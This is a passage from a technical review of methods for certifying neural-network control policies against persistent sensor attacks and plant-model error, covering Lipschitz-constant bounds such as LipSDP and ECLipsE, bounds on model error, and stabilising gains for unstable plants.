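For changes that the network can produce, the last two terms are never negative, so the first two add up to at most zero. With ρ = λ1 = λ2 = 1, the left side equals −(p − q − d)², which is never positive. Hence L ≤ 1, which is exact, whereas the product of the layer norms gives a bound of 2.

For a larger network, the left side is a quadratic expression in the changes at the input and at all the hidden neurons. It is never positive if and only if the symmetric matrix that defines it has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix's entries depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves. The software works to finite precision, so a careful user raises ρ slightly and checks the eigenvalues before relying on the result.

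LipSDP does not account for which neurons can be active together. For example, the network u = relu(y) − relu(−y) returns y, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Only one of its neurons is active at a time, but LipSDP's slope constraint allows both to have slope 1 at once. That would give u a slope of 2, so LipSDP returns a bound of 2.

This example also shows that the norm of the product of a network's weight matrices is not always a lower bound on L. For u = relu(y) − relu(−y), the product is 2, but the true constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues treated this norm as a lower bound in an experiment on networks with five hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The LipSDP bounds were close to the norm, and they concluded that LipSDP almost reaches the true constant. However, the norm is a lower bound only on what any method could prove from slopes between 0 and 1 alone, because those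 limits allow every slope to be 1. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP makes nearly full use of the slope information, but the true constants may be lower.

### An error in the most accurate variant

Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. They present the third variant, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate because it adds multipliers for every pair of neurons, but it is not valid.

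The extra constraints wrongly assume that the slope fact also holds for the difference between two neurons. For example, if the inputs of two relu neurons rise from 5 to 6 and from −5 to −4, both inputs change by 1, but the first output changes by 1 and the second stays at 0. The difference between the input changes is then 0 and the difference between the output changes is 1, but multiplying 0 by a slope between 0 and 1 always gives 0.

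*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) mentions published counterexamples to this variant and avoids them by using only the multipliers for single neurons. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the program with the original set of multipliers, so anyone who implements it from that formula should drop the multipliers for pairs of neurons. The other two variants don't use the pair multipliers and remain valid.

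### Deep networks

Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP-Neuron on a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory. It took about 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 12 minutes for one of 3,000. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each, they split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. This also took about 12 minutes, but the multiplication reintroduces some of the looseness of the layer-norm product.

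Each layer connects only to its neighbours, so most of the large matrix is zeros, and later methods take advantage of this. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones without losing accuracy.

ECLipsE, a method from 2024, goes through the network one layer at a time. Its inventors explain it and extend it in a later paper, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. After layer i, the method keeps a single matrix Mi with the property

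Δhiᵀ Mi Δhi ≤ ‖Δy‖²,

where Δhi is the change in the layer's outputs and ‖Δy‖ is the Euclidean size of the change in the measurement. It starts with M0 equal to the identity matrix. For slopes between 0 and 1, the next matrix is

Mi = Λi − ¼ Λi Wi Mi−1⁻¹ Wiᵀ Λi,

where Wi is the layer's weight matrix and Λi is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. This formula follows from the slope fact and from completing the square. If WN is the output matrix, then L² is at most the largest eigenvalue of WN MN−1⁻¹ WNᵀ.

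ECLipsE chooses each Λi with a small semidefinite program that also takes the next layer's weights into account. Its running time grows linearly with the number of layers, and its memory use does not grow. ECLipsE-Fast sets Λi = λi I, where λi is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Wi Mi−1⁻¹ Wiᵀ, so it solves no semidefinite program. For the absolute-value network, ECLipsE gives the exact value of 1, while ECLipsE-Fast gives λ1 = 1 and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41.

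*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents several variants that keep the speed of ECLipsE-Fast but use other formulas for the multipliers. According to Wang, Seiler and colleagues, these variants often give tighter bounds in practice. The paper also notes that methods based on LipSDP are still generally much less scalable than multiplying layer norms.

EP-LipSDP keeps the best bound that LipSDP can give. It rewrites LipSDP's program as an eigenvalue optimisation problem, which gradient-type methods can solve with much less memory than a standard solver. In tests by Wang, Seiler and colleagues, it still ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop when the network had 5,000 layers of 50 neurons. At that depth ECLipsE took more than an hour, and only the variants with closed formulas finished. LipSDP is fast enough for a policy like the cart-pole network of Wang and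 colleagues, which has 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

### From the Euclidean norm to the peak norm

LipSDP and the methods derived from it bound the Euclidean Lipschitz constant L2, which is the right constant for the energy-norm version of the certificate. A persistent attack requires the peak-norm constant, which is at most √n L2 for a network with n inputs. The factor √n appears because the Euclidean size of the input change can be as large as √n when each input changes by at most 1. The output adds no further factor, since the largest component of the action's change is never more than its Euclidean size.

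For the network u = relu(y1 + y2) + relu(y1 − y2), the Euclidean constant is 2, and LipSDP finds it exactly. Converting this constant to a peak-norm bound for two inputs gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83, although the true peak-norm constant is also 2. For a policy with four inputs, the converted bound can be twice the true constant. If the policy also reads the previous four measurements of each input, it has twenty inputs, and the bound can be 4.5 times the true constant. To be certified, the policy must then have a gain that is smaller by the same factor.

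Converting a Euclidean bound to the peak norm does not always make it loose. For u = y1 + y2, the Euclidean constant is √2 and the peak-norm constant is 2, so the converted bound is exact. The converted bound is loose when the output depends mainly on one input, as in u = 2y1, where both constants are 2.

Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula for converting between norms, but it does not cover the peak norm at both the input and the output. It would give a factor of 1 there, which is too small for the policy u = y1 + y2. Their derivation works only if the input norm is Euclidean or closer to the peak norm, and the output norm is Euclidean or closer to the sum of absolute values.

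Xu and Sivaranjani's method can also bound the effect of each input on each output separately. Adding these bounds across the inputs gives another peak-norm bound. This bound is exact for u = 2y1, but for the two-neuron network it is 2 + 1 = 3, which is looser than the converted bound of 2.83. Both bounds are valid, so one can use the smaller.

### Bounds for a limited range of measurements

The certificate requires the policy gain only for measurements up to y∞, and a network may be much less steep in that range than elsewhere. For example, the policy u = tanh(y + 1) − tanh(1) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 over all measurements, because the slope of tanh reaches 1. For measurements of magnitude up to 0.5, the neuron's input stays between 0.5 and 1.5, where the slope is at most 0.79. The gain over this range is 0.60, reached at y = −0.5.

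For ReLU networks, a local bound can be smaller than the global one only because of the biases. Without biases, multiplying the measurement by any positive number multiplies the action by the same number, so the gain and the Lipschitz constant are the same for every y∞.

Xu and Sivaranjani build local information into ECLipsE. Layer by layer, their method bounds how far each neuron's input can move from its value at the centre of the region, then replaces the general slope limits of 0 and 1 with the activation function's smallest and largest slopes in that range. They prove that narrower slope limits never worsen the optimal bound of the full semidefinite program. They also report that the result approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre for very small regions, though the region in a certificate is usually larger.

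Two details matter when using this method in a certificate. For a tanh neuron with inputs between a and b, the paper gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). This value is too low if zero lies between a and b, because the largest slope is then 1. The paper also uses a Euclidean ball as its region, while the certificate uses a box. A ball containing a box that extends y∞ in each of n directions needs a radius of √n y∞, so the method has to cover measurements that the certificate does not need.

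Bound propagation works directly on the box and in the peak norm. It first computes the range of every neuron's input. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if that range is positive, slope 0 if it is negative, and an unknown slope between 0 and 1 if it contains zero. Multiplying the weight matrices by these slope ranges gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian, and the largest possible absolute row sum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

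If the neurons in the two-neuron network have slopes s1 and s2, the Jacobian is (s1 + s2, s1 − s2). Around zero both slopes are unknown, so the first entry lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. Adding the largest absolute values gives a bound of 2 + 1 = 3, which is too high because the two entries cannot reach their extremes together. Branch and bound removes this error by considering separately the cases where each neuron is on or off. The Jacobian is then (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0), and the bound falls to the exact value of 2. The number of cases can double with each undecided neuron, so for larger networks the method splits only where it helps most and stops when time runs out, with a bound that is valid whenever it stops.

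The table compares the peak-norm bounds that these methods give for the three small networks, over a box around zero.

| Method | relu(y) + relu(−y) | relu(y) − relu(−y) | relu(y1 + y2) + relu(y1 − y2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of peak norms | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Product of Euclidean norms, converted | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| ECLipsE-Fast, converted | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| LipSDP, converted | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
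| Bound propagation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bound propagation with all cases split | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) deals with this quantity, the peak-norm constant over a box. According to that paper, a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues, which combines bound propagation on Jacobians with branch and bound, is almost as tight as exact mixed-integer programming and can handle somewhat larger networks. Xu and Sivaranjani list two other methods for the peak norm, both from 2020: a mixed-integer program by Jordan and Dimakis and a polynomial relaxation by Latorre and colleagues. For a small policy under a persistent attack, such methods fit the certificate better than LipSDP because they don't need the conversion or the larger region.

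### Why sampling is not enough

The certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which random sampling can't provide. Sampling is much simpler, since it only computes the network's slope at many random measurements and takes the largest, but every sampled slope is at most the true Lipschitz constant, so the result is a lower bound.

The gap can be large even with many samples. Suppose a policy has four inputs, each between −1 and 1, and is steep only where all four exceed 0.9. This corner makes up about six millionths of the input space, so 100,000 random samples miss it more often than not. An attacker who knows the network can compute where the corner is and try to steer the measurement there.

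A method called CLEVER estimates the largest gradient by sampling gradients and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The estimate can be larger than any sampled gradient, but Fazlyab and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

Wang and colleagues themselves used sampling when they tested Lemma 1 on the cart-pole. They needed the local constant of the residual policy, which is the network minus a linear part K0 y, and they knew of no tool that could bound it tightly. They acknowledge that the sampled constant is only a lower bound and that Lemma 1 therefore gives no safety certificate in that experiment. The sampled constant makes Lemma 1 look better than it is, but their stronger test still did better.

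Bound propagation can close this gap. Subtracting K0 y from the policy subtracts the fixed matrix K0 from its Jacobian, so one can subtract each entry of K0 from the range of the corresponding Jacobian entry before adding up the rows. The residual is small only because the network and the linear part nearly cancel, so bounding them separately and adding the two bounds would be valid but too loose to be useful.

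### Networks built to a chosen Lipschitz constant

Instead of measuring the constant after training, a designer can fix it beforehand. Wei and colleagues describe three types of layer that never enlarge a Euclidean difference, whatever values training gives to their parameters:

- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its Euclidean norm.
- Orthogonal layers use matrices whose rows or columns are perpendicular and of length 1. A formula called the Cayley transform produces such matrices from freely trainable numbers.
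- Sandwich layers place the activation function between two matrices and constrain the pair jointly. The product of the two norms may exceed 1, although the layer as a whole never enlarges a difference.

Multiplying the input and the output of a stack of such layers by √γ gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. Limiting the action to what the motor can deliver does not increase the constant.

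The main advantage for the certificate is that the bound holds for all measurements, so condition (3) is no longer needed. In the room example, a network with one input, a constant of 0.8 and an output of zero when its input is zero keeps the state within two thirds of the attack bound. This holds for attacks of any size, provided the linear plant model and its error bound also hold at that size. With more inputs, the designer has to account for the conversion between norms. To guarantee a peak-norm constant of 0.8 with four inputs, the Euclidean constant must be 0.4.

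A low Lipschitz constant also limits what the controller can do. In the cart-pole model, gravity adds 0.316 θ to the turning speed at each step, and the action removes 0.0293 u. The policy has to push with more than 0.316/0.0293 ≈ 10.8 newtons per radian to overcome gravity, so no smooth policy with a Lipschitz constant of 5 can keep the pole upright. Wei and colleagues accept that their networks can represent fewer functions than unconstrained ones, and suggest a larger constant for the controller where the limit is too tight. Another option is to stabilise the system with a linear controller and use the constrained network only for a correction.

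Fazlyab and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in image classifiers, although they used training methods that encourage robustness instead of building in a fixed Lipschitz constant. As they trained for larger perturbations, the Lipschitz constants and the accuracy both fell. A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a controller balances a pole, so this is only indirect evidence of what a constrained policy would lose.

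When a sensor reading is false, a constrained policy changes its action at that step by at most γ times the Euclidean size of the error. This bound alone does not limit the change in the state, which depends on how the errors add up around the loop. Wei and colleagues' guarantee does not cover sensor attacks either, because their disturbances act on the plant while the controller reads the exact state. For a sensor attack, a designer still has to put γ into condition (2) and check that the product is below 1.

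## How the error of the plant model is bounded

The gain γΔ of the uncertainty block depends on how the physical plant differs from its model, so any bound on it rests on measurements of the plant or assumptions about it. A designer can bound the policy gain by calculation alone, because the network's weights are known exactly.

### What a larger model error costs

In the room example, β1 = 2γΔ. With a policy gain of 0.8, the left side of condition (2) is

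β2 = 0.8 (0.4 + 0.8 γΔ / (1 − β1)) = 0.32 / (1 − β1).

The policy gain holds for measurements up to 1 and M = 1, so the certified attack is 1 − β2.

| γΔ | β1 | β2 | Certified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.34 | 0.68 | 1 | none |

Raising γΔ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the certified attack by 0.08, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces it by 0.27. The certificate fails at β1 = 0.68, well before condition (1) does. This limit is exact for the worst policy. At γΔ = 0.34, the room can keep 84 per cent of its excess warmth, and the miswired thermostat adds the other 16 per cent, so the warmth never fades.

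If the attack also reaches α, the input of the uncertainty block, then M contains the factor 1/(1 − β1) too, and the size of the certified attack falls even faster.

### What the uncertainty block can stand for

The simplest model error is a wrong parameter. Suppose the cart-pole model uses 0.5 for the pole's length parameter l, while the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The gravity term and the action term in the equation for the turning speed are both proportional to 1/l, so the correction is

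δ = (0.5/l − 1)(0.316 θ − 0.0293 u).

If α is the second bracket, γΔ is 0.11. Wang and colleagues note that the block can also represent an attacker who changes the plant's physical parameters.

Another source of error is a nonlinearity that the model leaves out. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, study a robot arm that hangs from a joint and obeys

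dω/dt = −10 sin θ − 2ω + τ,

where τ is the controller's torque. Their linear model replaces sin θ with θ, which leaves the error θ − sin θ for the uncertainty block. For angles up to a right angle, this error is at most 0.364 times θ. That number is a gain and not a Lipschitz constant, since the slope of θ − sin θ reaches 1 at a right angle.

The block Δ can also have memory, so it can represent dynamics that the model omits. Suppose the heater in the room reacts one step late, and the model has no other error. The correction is then δ[t] = 0.2(u[t−1] − u[t]). Its size reaches 0.4, twice the heater's own effect in one step, when the action flips between −1 and 1. With α = u and γΔ = 0.4, β2 rises to 0.96, and the certified attack drops from 0.68 to 0.04. If the designer puts the delay into the plant model instead, the peak gain g_yu stays at 0.4 and the certified attack stays at 0.68. Modeling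 the known dynamics and leaving only the remaining error to Δ can therefore certify a larger attack.

Some errors do not vanish when α is zero. For example, a constant draught cools the room even when it is at its target temperature, so no finite γΔ can bound the draught's effect. The designer can treat the draught as another component of w, which enters through B_w.

### From matrix errors to γΔ

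Often the designer knows only how far each entry of A and B might be wrong. Let A* and B* be the true matrices. The model error is then

δ = (A* − A) x + (B* − B) u.

If the entries of A* − A are at most those of Δ_A in magnitude, and likewise for B* − B and Δ_B, then

|δ| ≤ Δ_A |x| + Δ_B |u| = Γ |α|, with Γ = [Δ_A Δ_B] and α = (x, u).

The bars denote the absolute value of each component, and the inequality holds component by component. No component of α exceeds the peak norm of α, so the largest row sum of Γ is a valid γΔ.

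This form loses some information. For the pole it gives |δ| ≤ 0.035|θ| + 0.0033|u|, which adds two effects that cancel when the push roughly balances gravity. Replacing Γ with a single gain loses more, because it weights a radian and a newton equally.

Suppose the heater's effect in the room example is also uncertain and lies between 0.18 and 0.22. Then Γ = (0.1, 0.02) and γΔ = 0.12. The action is now part of α, so g_αu rises from 0.4 to 1, and the certified attack falls from 0.60 to 0.43. The designer can recover most of this loss by changing units. Replacing u with 0.4u in α gives Γ = (0.1, 0.05), γΔ = 0.15 and g_αu = 0.4, which raises the certified attack to 0.54. Using the entries of Γ separately, as Wang and colleagues' stronger test does, gives 0.56, which is the exact limit for the worst policy.

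### The region where the bound holds

A linear model of a nonlinear plant usually gets less accurate farther from the operating point, so γΔ depends on how far the plant may move. For the robot arm, the smallest valid γΔ over angles up to r is 1 − (sin r)/r. The peak gain from the error θ − sin θ to the angle is 2.08, computed with an integral instead of the sum because the arm's model is in continuous time.

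| Largest angle (radians) | γΔ | β1 | 1/(1 − β1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 1.57 (a right angle) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 22 |

At about 1.85 radians β1 reaches 1, and no certificate of this kind is possible, however gentle the policy.

Lemma 1 assumes that γΔ holds for signals of every size. If it holds only while α stays within some bound α∞, the certificate needs a fourth condition:

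(g_αu γπ y∞ + g_αw w∞) / (1 − β1) ≤ α∞.

The left side bounds the largest α that can occur while the other three conditions hold. The induction over time still works, because α at any step depends on the model error only up to the previous step. In the original room example, the left side equals the earlier bound of 0.4 degrees on the state, so the designer has to show that γΔ = 0.1 only for deviations up to that size.

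Setting a wider range with α∞ leaves more room for the signals but usually raises γΔ, which also increases the signals' bounds.

### Estimating the error from data

Without a model, both the matrices and Γ have to come from measurements. Wang and colleagues tried this on the nonlinear cart-pole, treating the simulator as a black box. In each episode they applied random actions for 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, and recorded the states. Much longer episodes would take the pole far from upright, because without a controller a small lean from rest grows about fivefold in 30 steps.

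They then fitted A and B by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors

‖x[t+1] − A x[t] − B u[t]‖²

over all steps and episodes. To judge the error of this fit, they repeated it on 100 bootstrap samples, which are data sets that imitate a repetition of the experiment. For each of the 20 entries of A and B, they took the largest deviation of any refit from the original fit as the corresponding entry of Γ.

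Wang and colleagues say experience shows that this Γ bounds the model error with high probability, but they do not prove it. If we make the generous assumption that the true error of an entry behaves like the deviation of one more refit, it exceeds the largest of 100 deviations with probability 1/101. Two of the simulator's four equations are exactly linear, which leaves about ten entries whose bounds could be too small. The chance that at least one of them is too small could be as high as 10 per cent.

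Nonlinearity is a bigger problem. As the number of episodes grows, the refits agree more closely and Γ shrinks, but the error from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear plant remains. For example, with unlimited data and angles spread evenly between −1 and 1, every refit of a line aθ to sin θ gives a = 0.904, so the bootstrap bound is zero. But sin θ is close to θ for small angles, so a sound bound on the error of this fit is 0.096.

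The simulator's equations contain no noise, so if they were linear, every refit to sufficiently varied data would recover the same matrices. The spread that Wang and colleagues found therefore comes from the nonlinearity, but it measures how much the best linear fit varies between refits, not how far the plant departs from that fit. With 100 episodes, their certified region came close to the one for the true linearised model. This shows that the fit had stabilised, but it does not show that Γ covered the nonlinear plant.

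For a stronger guarantee, Wang and colleagues point to the finite-sample bounds in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017) by Dean, Mania and colleagues, which hold under certain technical conditions. Such a bound gives a maximum distance between the fitted matrices and the true ones that holds with, say, 99 per cent probability after a given number of episodes. It could replace the 100 refits, and the whole certificate would then hold with that probability.

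Such a bound is valid only if true matrices exist, so a nonlinear plant needs a separate allowance for its curvature. If the equations are known, the designer can bound the ratio of the remaining error to α over the whole region. Otherwise the designer must assume a limit on the curvature. For one state variable, if the second derivative never exceeds c in magnitude, linearising at the operating point leaves an error of gain at most cr/2 for deviations up to r. Data from the region can support this assumption, but finitely many samples cannot prove it.

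### Interval matrices, noisy data and reference models

More recent methods include the model error in the stability proof without first reducing it to a gain. Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025), start from the same information as Γ, a lower and an upper limit for every entry of A and B. They describe the network's activation functions by quadratic constraints and look for a single function V(x) = xᵀPx that decreases at every step for all plants within those limits.

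Checking every plant exactly is NP-hard. It is sufficient to check the corner cases, in which each entry in the plant model takes one of its two limits. However, a plant with four states and one action can have 2²⁰ corner cases, about a million. Zhang and Xu also derive weaker conditions that avoid listing the corners. For three carts joined by springs and dampers, the fastest version took 0.17 seconds instead of 673. The certified region of starting states from which the carts return to rest lost less than 1 per cent of its volume. For an inverted pendulum of uncertain length, the region shrank as the uncertainty grew.

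The proof assumes that the policy reads the exact state and outputs zero when the state is zero. It shows that the plant returns to rest, but it includes no attack signal, so it gives no bound on the effect of false readings.

*Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) derives stability conditions directly from recorded states and actions, without a plant model. It assumes that the plant is linear and that the total energy of the noise in the data has a known limit. The conditions cover every linear plant that could have produced the data. If the noise limit is correct, the conclusion is certain, whereas the bootstrap gives a bound that only probably holds.

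The number of samples must equal the number of states plus the number of actions, so a linearised pendulum needed three. The certified region had an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it, even though the noise limit kept each error below about 0.0007. Because the method uses a fixed number of samples, a longer experiment cannot average the noise out.

The samples must also be varied enough to separate the effect of the action from that of the state, which is impossible if the policy applies u = Kx throughout the recording. Random actions, like those in the cart-pole episodes, avoid this problem. As in the interval method, the policy reads the exact state. The noise appears only in the data, and the loop that Zhang and colleagues certify has no disturbances.

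Zenati and Aouf bound how far the real loop can deviate from a trusted reference loop, which consists of a linear plant and a conventional controller. Both loops start from the same state and receive the same commands. The bound limits the energy norm of the difference between their outputs, relative to the combined energy norm of the command and the reference state. Because the reference loop is linear, its motion is easy to compute. Adding a bound on that motion to the bound on the difference limits the motion of the real plant.

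For the robot arm, the reported upper bound on the ratio is 0.04009, but this figure needs checking because it is inconsistent with the printed derivatives. Those derivatives imply that, near rest, the network adds a torque of 11.21 per radian in the direction of the displacement, while gravity's restoring torque is only 10 per radian. An arm with that controller would drift away from rest, and the ratio would have no finite bound.

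The bound on the nonlinearity also holds only for arm angles up to 90 degrees, so the result needs a limit on how far the commands can move the arm. An energy bound alone does not provide this limit, but Zenati and Aouf also derive a bound on the peak of the difference, which could. Both bounds require that the commands have finite energy and that the network receives measurements without error. Applying the same approach to a persistent sensor attack would require peak norms for the input as well as the output.

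## Plants that are unstable without the controller

The three conditions assume a plant that settles down by itself after a push. Consider one that does not:

x[t+1] = 1.1 x[t] + 0.2 u[t], y[t] = x[t] + w[t],

with no model error. Without a controller, any deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. A single action of size 1 changes the measurement by 0.2 one step later, then by 0.22, 0.242 and so on. The sum of these numbers is infinite, so g_yu is infinite and condition (2) fails for every policy gain above zero.

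If a policy is known only to keep its action to at most γπ times the measurement, it may never act at all, and the state of an unstable plant would then grow without limit. A test based only on this upper bound must therefore reject every policy, whichever measure of the plant it uses. To certify an unstable plant, the test must also show that the policy pushes back hard enough and in the right direction.

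### Moving a linear part of the policy into the plant

Wang and colleagues supply this information by splitting the policy into two parts:

u[t] = K0 y[t] + u0[t], with u0[t] = π0(y[t]).

K0 is a fixed matrix, and the residual policy π0(y) = π(y) − K0 y is whatever remains of the network. Substituting this action and y = Cx + D_w w into the plant equations gives

x[t+1] = (A + B K0 C) x[t] + B u0[t] + (B K0 D_w + B_w) w[t] + B_δ δ[t]

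y[t] = C x[t] + D_w w[t]

α[t] = (C_α + D_αu K0 C) x[t] + D_αu u0[t] + (D_αu K0 D_w + D_αw) w[t]

The split is exact because the two parts always add up to the network's action. The new equations have the same form as the old ones, with u0 in place of u. If the spectral radius of A + B K0 C is below 1, all six peak gains are finite and the three conditions apply as before, with γπ now denoting the gain of the residual policy. Condition (1) now describes the plant and its model error with the linear part of the policy active.

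The linear part of the policy, K0, is now part of the plant, and it also receives the falsified measurements. The attack therefore enters the state equation through B K0 D_w, even if the attacker can reach only the sensors and B_w is zero. If the model error depends on the action, the attack also reaches the input of the uncertainty block through D_αu K0 D_w.

For the pole on the cart, K0 must exceed 10.8 newtons per radian to overcome gravity, so the designer cannot make this new path for the attack arbitrarily weak.

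### What the attacker gains

With K0 = −3, the one-variable plant becomes

x[t+1] = 0.5 x[t] + 0.2 u0[t] − 0.6 w[t].

The coefficient of x, called the system's pole, moves from 1.1 to 0.5, and g_yu falls from infinity to 0.4. The measurement's response to the attack is 1, −0.6, −0.3, −0.15 and so on, and the absolute values sum to g_yw = 2.2.

Suppose the policy is u = −3y + 0.6 y|y| for |y| ≤ 2, which flattens out like a motor approaching its limit. The residual policy, 0.6 y|y|, has magnitude 2.4 at |y| = 2, so its gain over this range is 1.2 and β2 = 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Condition (3) becomes 2.2 w∞ / 0.52 ≤ 2, and the largest certified attack is about 0.47. If the plant's own pole were at 0.5 and π0 alone controlled it, g_yw would be 1 and the largest certified attack would be 1.04, so having to stabilise the plant reduces the certified attack by more than half.

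No other K0 avoids this, because g_yw is at least 2.1 for this plant. It reaches that value at K0 = −5.5. The lower bound comes from an attack that starts with a small false reading to set the state moving. The attacker then cancels the deviation in the sensor, so the measurement stays at zero until the state reaches w∞. The policy applies no control when the measurement is zero, so the next state is 1.1 w∞. If the attacker now adds w∞ instead of subtracting it, the measurement is 2.1 w∞.

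The certificate itself is also conservative. For this policy, the measurement stays within 2 for every attack up to about 0.9. The state deviates most when the false reading hides most of the deviation. When this happens, the measurement is only about 0.19 and the residual action is almost zero, but the small-gain bound still allows for a residual action of 2.4.

### Choosing K0 from the policy

Wang and colleagues give two ways to choose K0. If the policy outputs zero at a zero measurement and is differentiable there, K0 can be its slope at zero, or its Jacobian if there are several signals. The residual then has no linear part near zero:

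π0(0) = 0, and ‖π0(y)‖ / ‖y‖ → 0 as y → 0.

Shrinking y∞ therefore makes the gain of the residual, and with it β2, as small as desired. If the linear part stabilises the plant and condition (1) holds, the certificate always covers some nonzero attack size, though it may be tiny. *Approximate Feedback Linearization for a Nonlinear Hyperbolic PDE Class* (2026) relies on the same property for a plant described by a partial differential equation. Its feedback law is a series without a linear term, so the law's Lipschitz constant vanishes at the origin and grows with the region.

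A local stability lemma goes with this choice. Wang and colleagues adapt it from a textbook and leave out the attack and the model error:

- If the spectral radius of A + B K0 C is below 1, then x = 0 is locally asymptotically stable, meaning that the state stays near zero and returns to it after any small enough displacement.
- If the spectral radius is above 1, then x = 0 is unstable.

If the linearized closed loop has spectral radius exactly 1, the lemma does not apply, and stability depends on the nonlinear residual. For example, take x[t+1] = x[t] + 0.2u[t] with the policy −y³ or +y³. Both policies have slope zero at the origin, so the spectral radius is 1 in either case, but only −y³ brings nearby states back to the origin.

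The second way looks at a whole region. Certification tools can compute two linear functions that enclose the policy,

K_L y + b_L ≤ π(y) ≤ K_U y + b_U for all |y| ≤ y_ref,

and K0 is the average (K_L + K_U)/2. In the example, −2.4y − 1.2 and −2.4y + 1.2 are valid bounds up to 2, which gives K0 = −2.4. The choice of K0 changes only the proof and not the loop, so a designer can try several values and keep the best result. For measurements up to 2:

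| K0 | Pole | g_yw | Gain of the residual | β2 | Certified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 0 | 2.10 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| −3 (slope at zero) | 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| −2.4 (average over the region) | 0.62 | 2.26 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| −1.8 | 0.74 | 2.38 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The most strongly stabilising K0 is a poor choice here because it differs greatly from the policy. Setting K0 to the policy's average slope over the region, rather than its slope at zero, halves the residual, which outweighs the slightly slower plant.

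A ReLU network without biases usually has no well-defined slope at zero, because all its neurons switch there. For example, a policy might output −3y for positive measurements y and −2y for negative ones. Using the average slope K0 = −2.5 as the linear gain leaves a residual with gain 0.5 for measurements of any size, so β2 = 0.25 and the measurement never exceeds three times the attack, however large the attack is.

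Wang and colleagues also suggest the second method for policies whose slope at zero, K, does not stabilise the plant. The method helps with these policies only under their stronger test, which replaces the gain with a range of outputs. The three conditions cannot certify such a policy with any K0. If they held, they would hold for every residual within the same gain, including the linear residual (K − K0)y. This would imply that A + BKC is stable, which contradicts the assumption that K does not stabilise the plant.

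### Finding a stabilising gain from scratch

If neither candidate works, the designer needs some other K0 that makes A + B K0 C stable. Control engineers call this problem static output feedback stabilisation. It is easy when the policy reads the full state. *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) points to an efficient test for that case and to a semidefinite program that also finds the gain.

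With fewer sensors there may be no solution. Suppose the controller reads only the lean of the pole and pushes with k newtons per radian. The equations for lean and turning speed then have the matrix

[1, 0.02; 0.316 − 0.0293k, 1].

The closed loop's two eigenvalues add up to 2 for any k, so they cannot both be smaller than 1 in magnitude. To stabilize the plant, the controller also needs the turning speed, or an earlier reading from which to estimate it.

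Wang and colleagues note that the general problem can be NP-hard, citing a 1997 paper by Blondel and Tsitsiklis. However, Löfberg (2026) explains in *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* that the 1997 result covers only gains whose entries must lie in prescribed intervals. Under that restriction, even the full-state problem is NP-hard, although it is easy when the gains are unrestricted. The unrestricted general problem stayed open until 2026, when several preprints proved it NP-hard in different ways. Löfberg started from the problem of ordering objects so that certain ones lie between others, while Barkai and Shames (2026), in *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*, started from the problem of finding numbers with a given sum.

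The proof by Ahmadi and colleagues applies to the discrete-time plants considered here, since it covers both discrete and continuous time. The problem remains NP-hard with a single sensor and with matrix entries of moderate size. Ahmadi and colleagues also construct plants that can be stabilised, but only by gains with an entry so close to zero that writing it down takes exponentially many digits.

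*Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for continuous-time plants with fixed numbers of actions and measurements, an exact algorithm can find a stabilising gain, or prove that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the plant's description. The polynomial's exponent grows with the number of independent entries in the gain, so the method suits plants with many states but few sensors and motors.

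These results have limited importance for a certificate because the trained policy already supplies candidates for K0, and checking one takes only an eigenvalue calculation. A gain found from scratch would also have to lie close to the policy, or the residual would be too large to pass condition (2).

### Bounding the residual over a region

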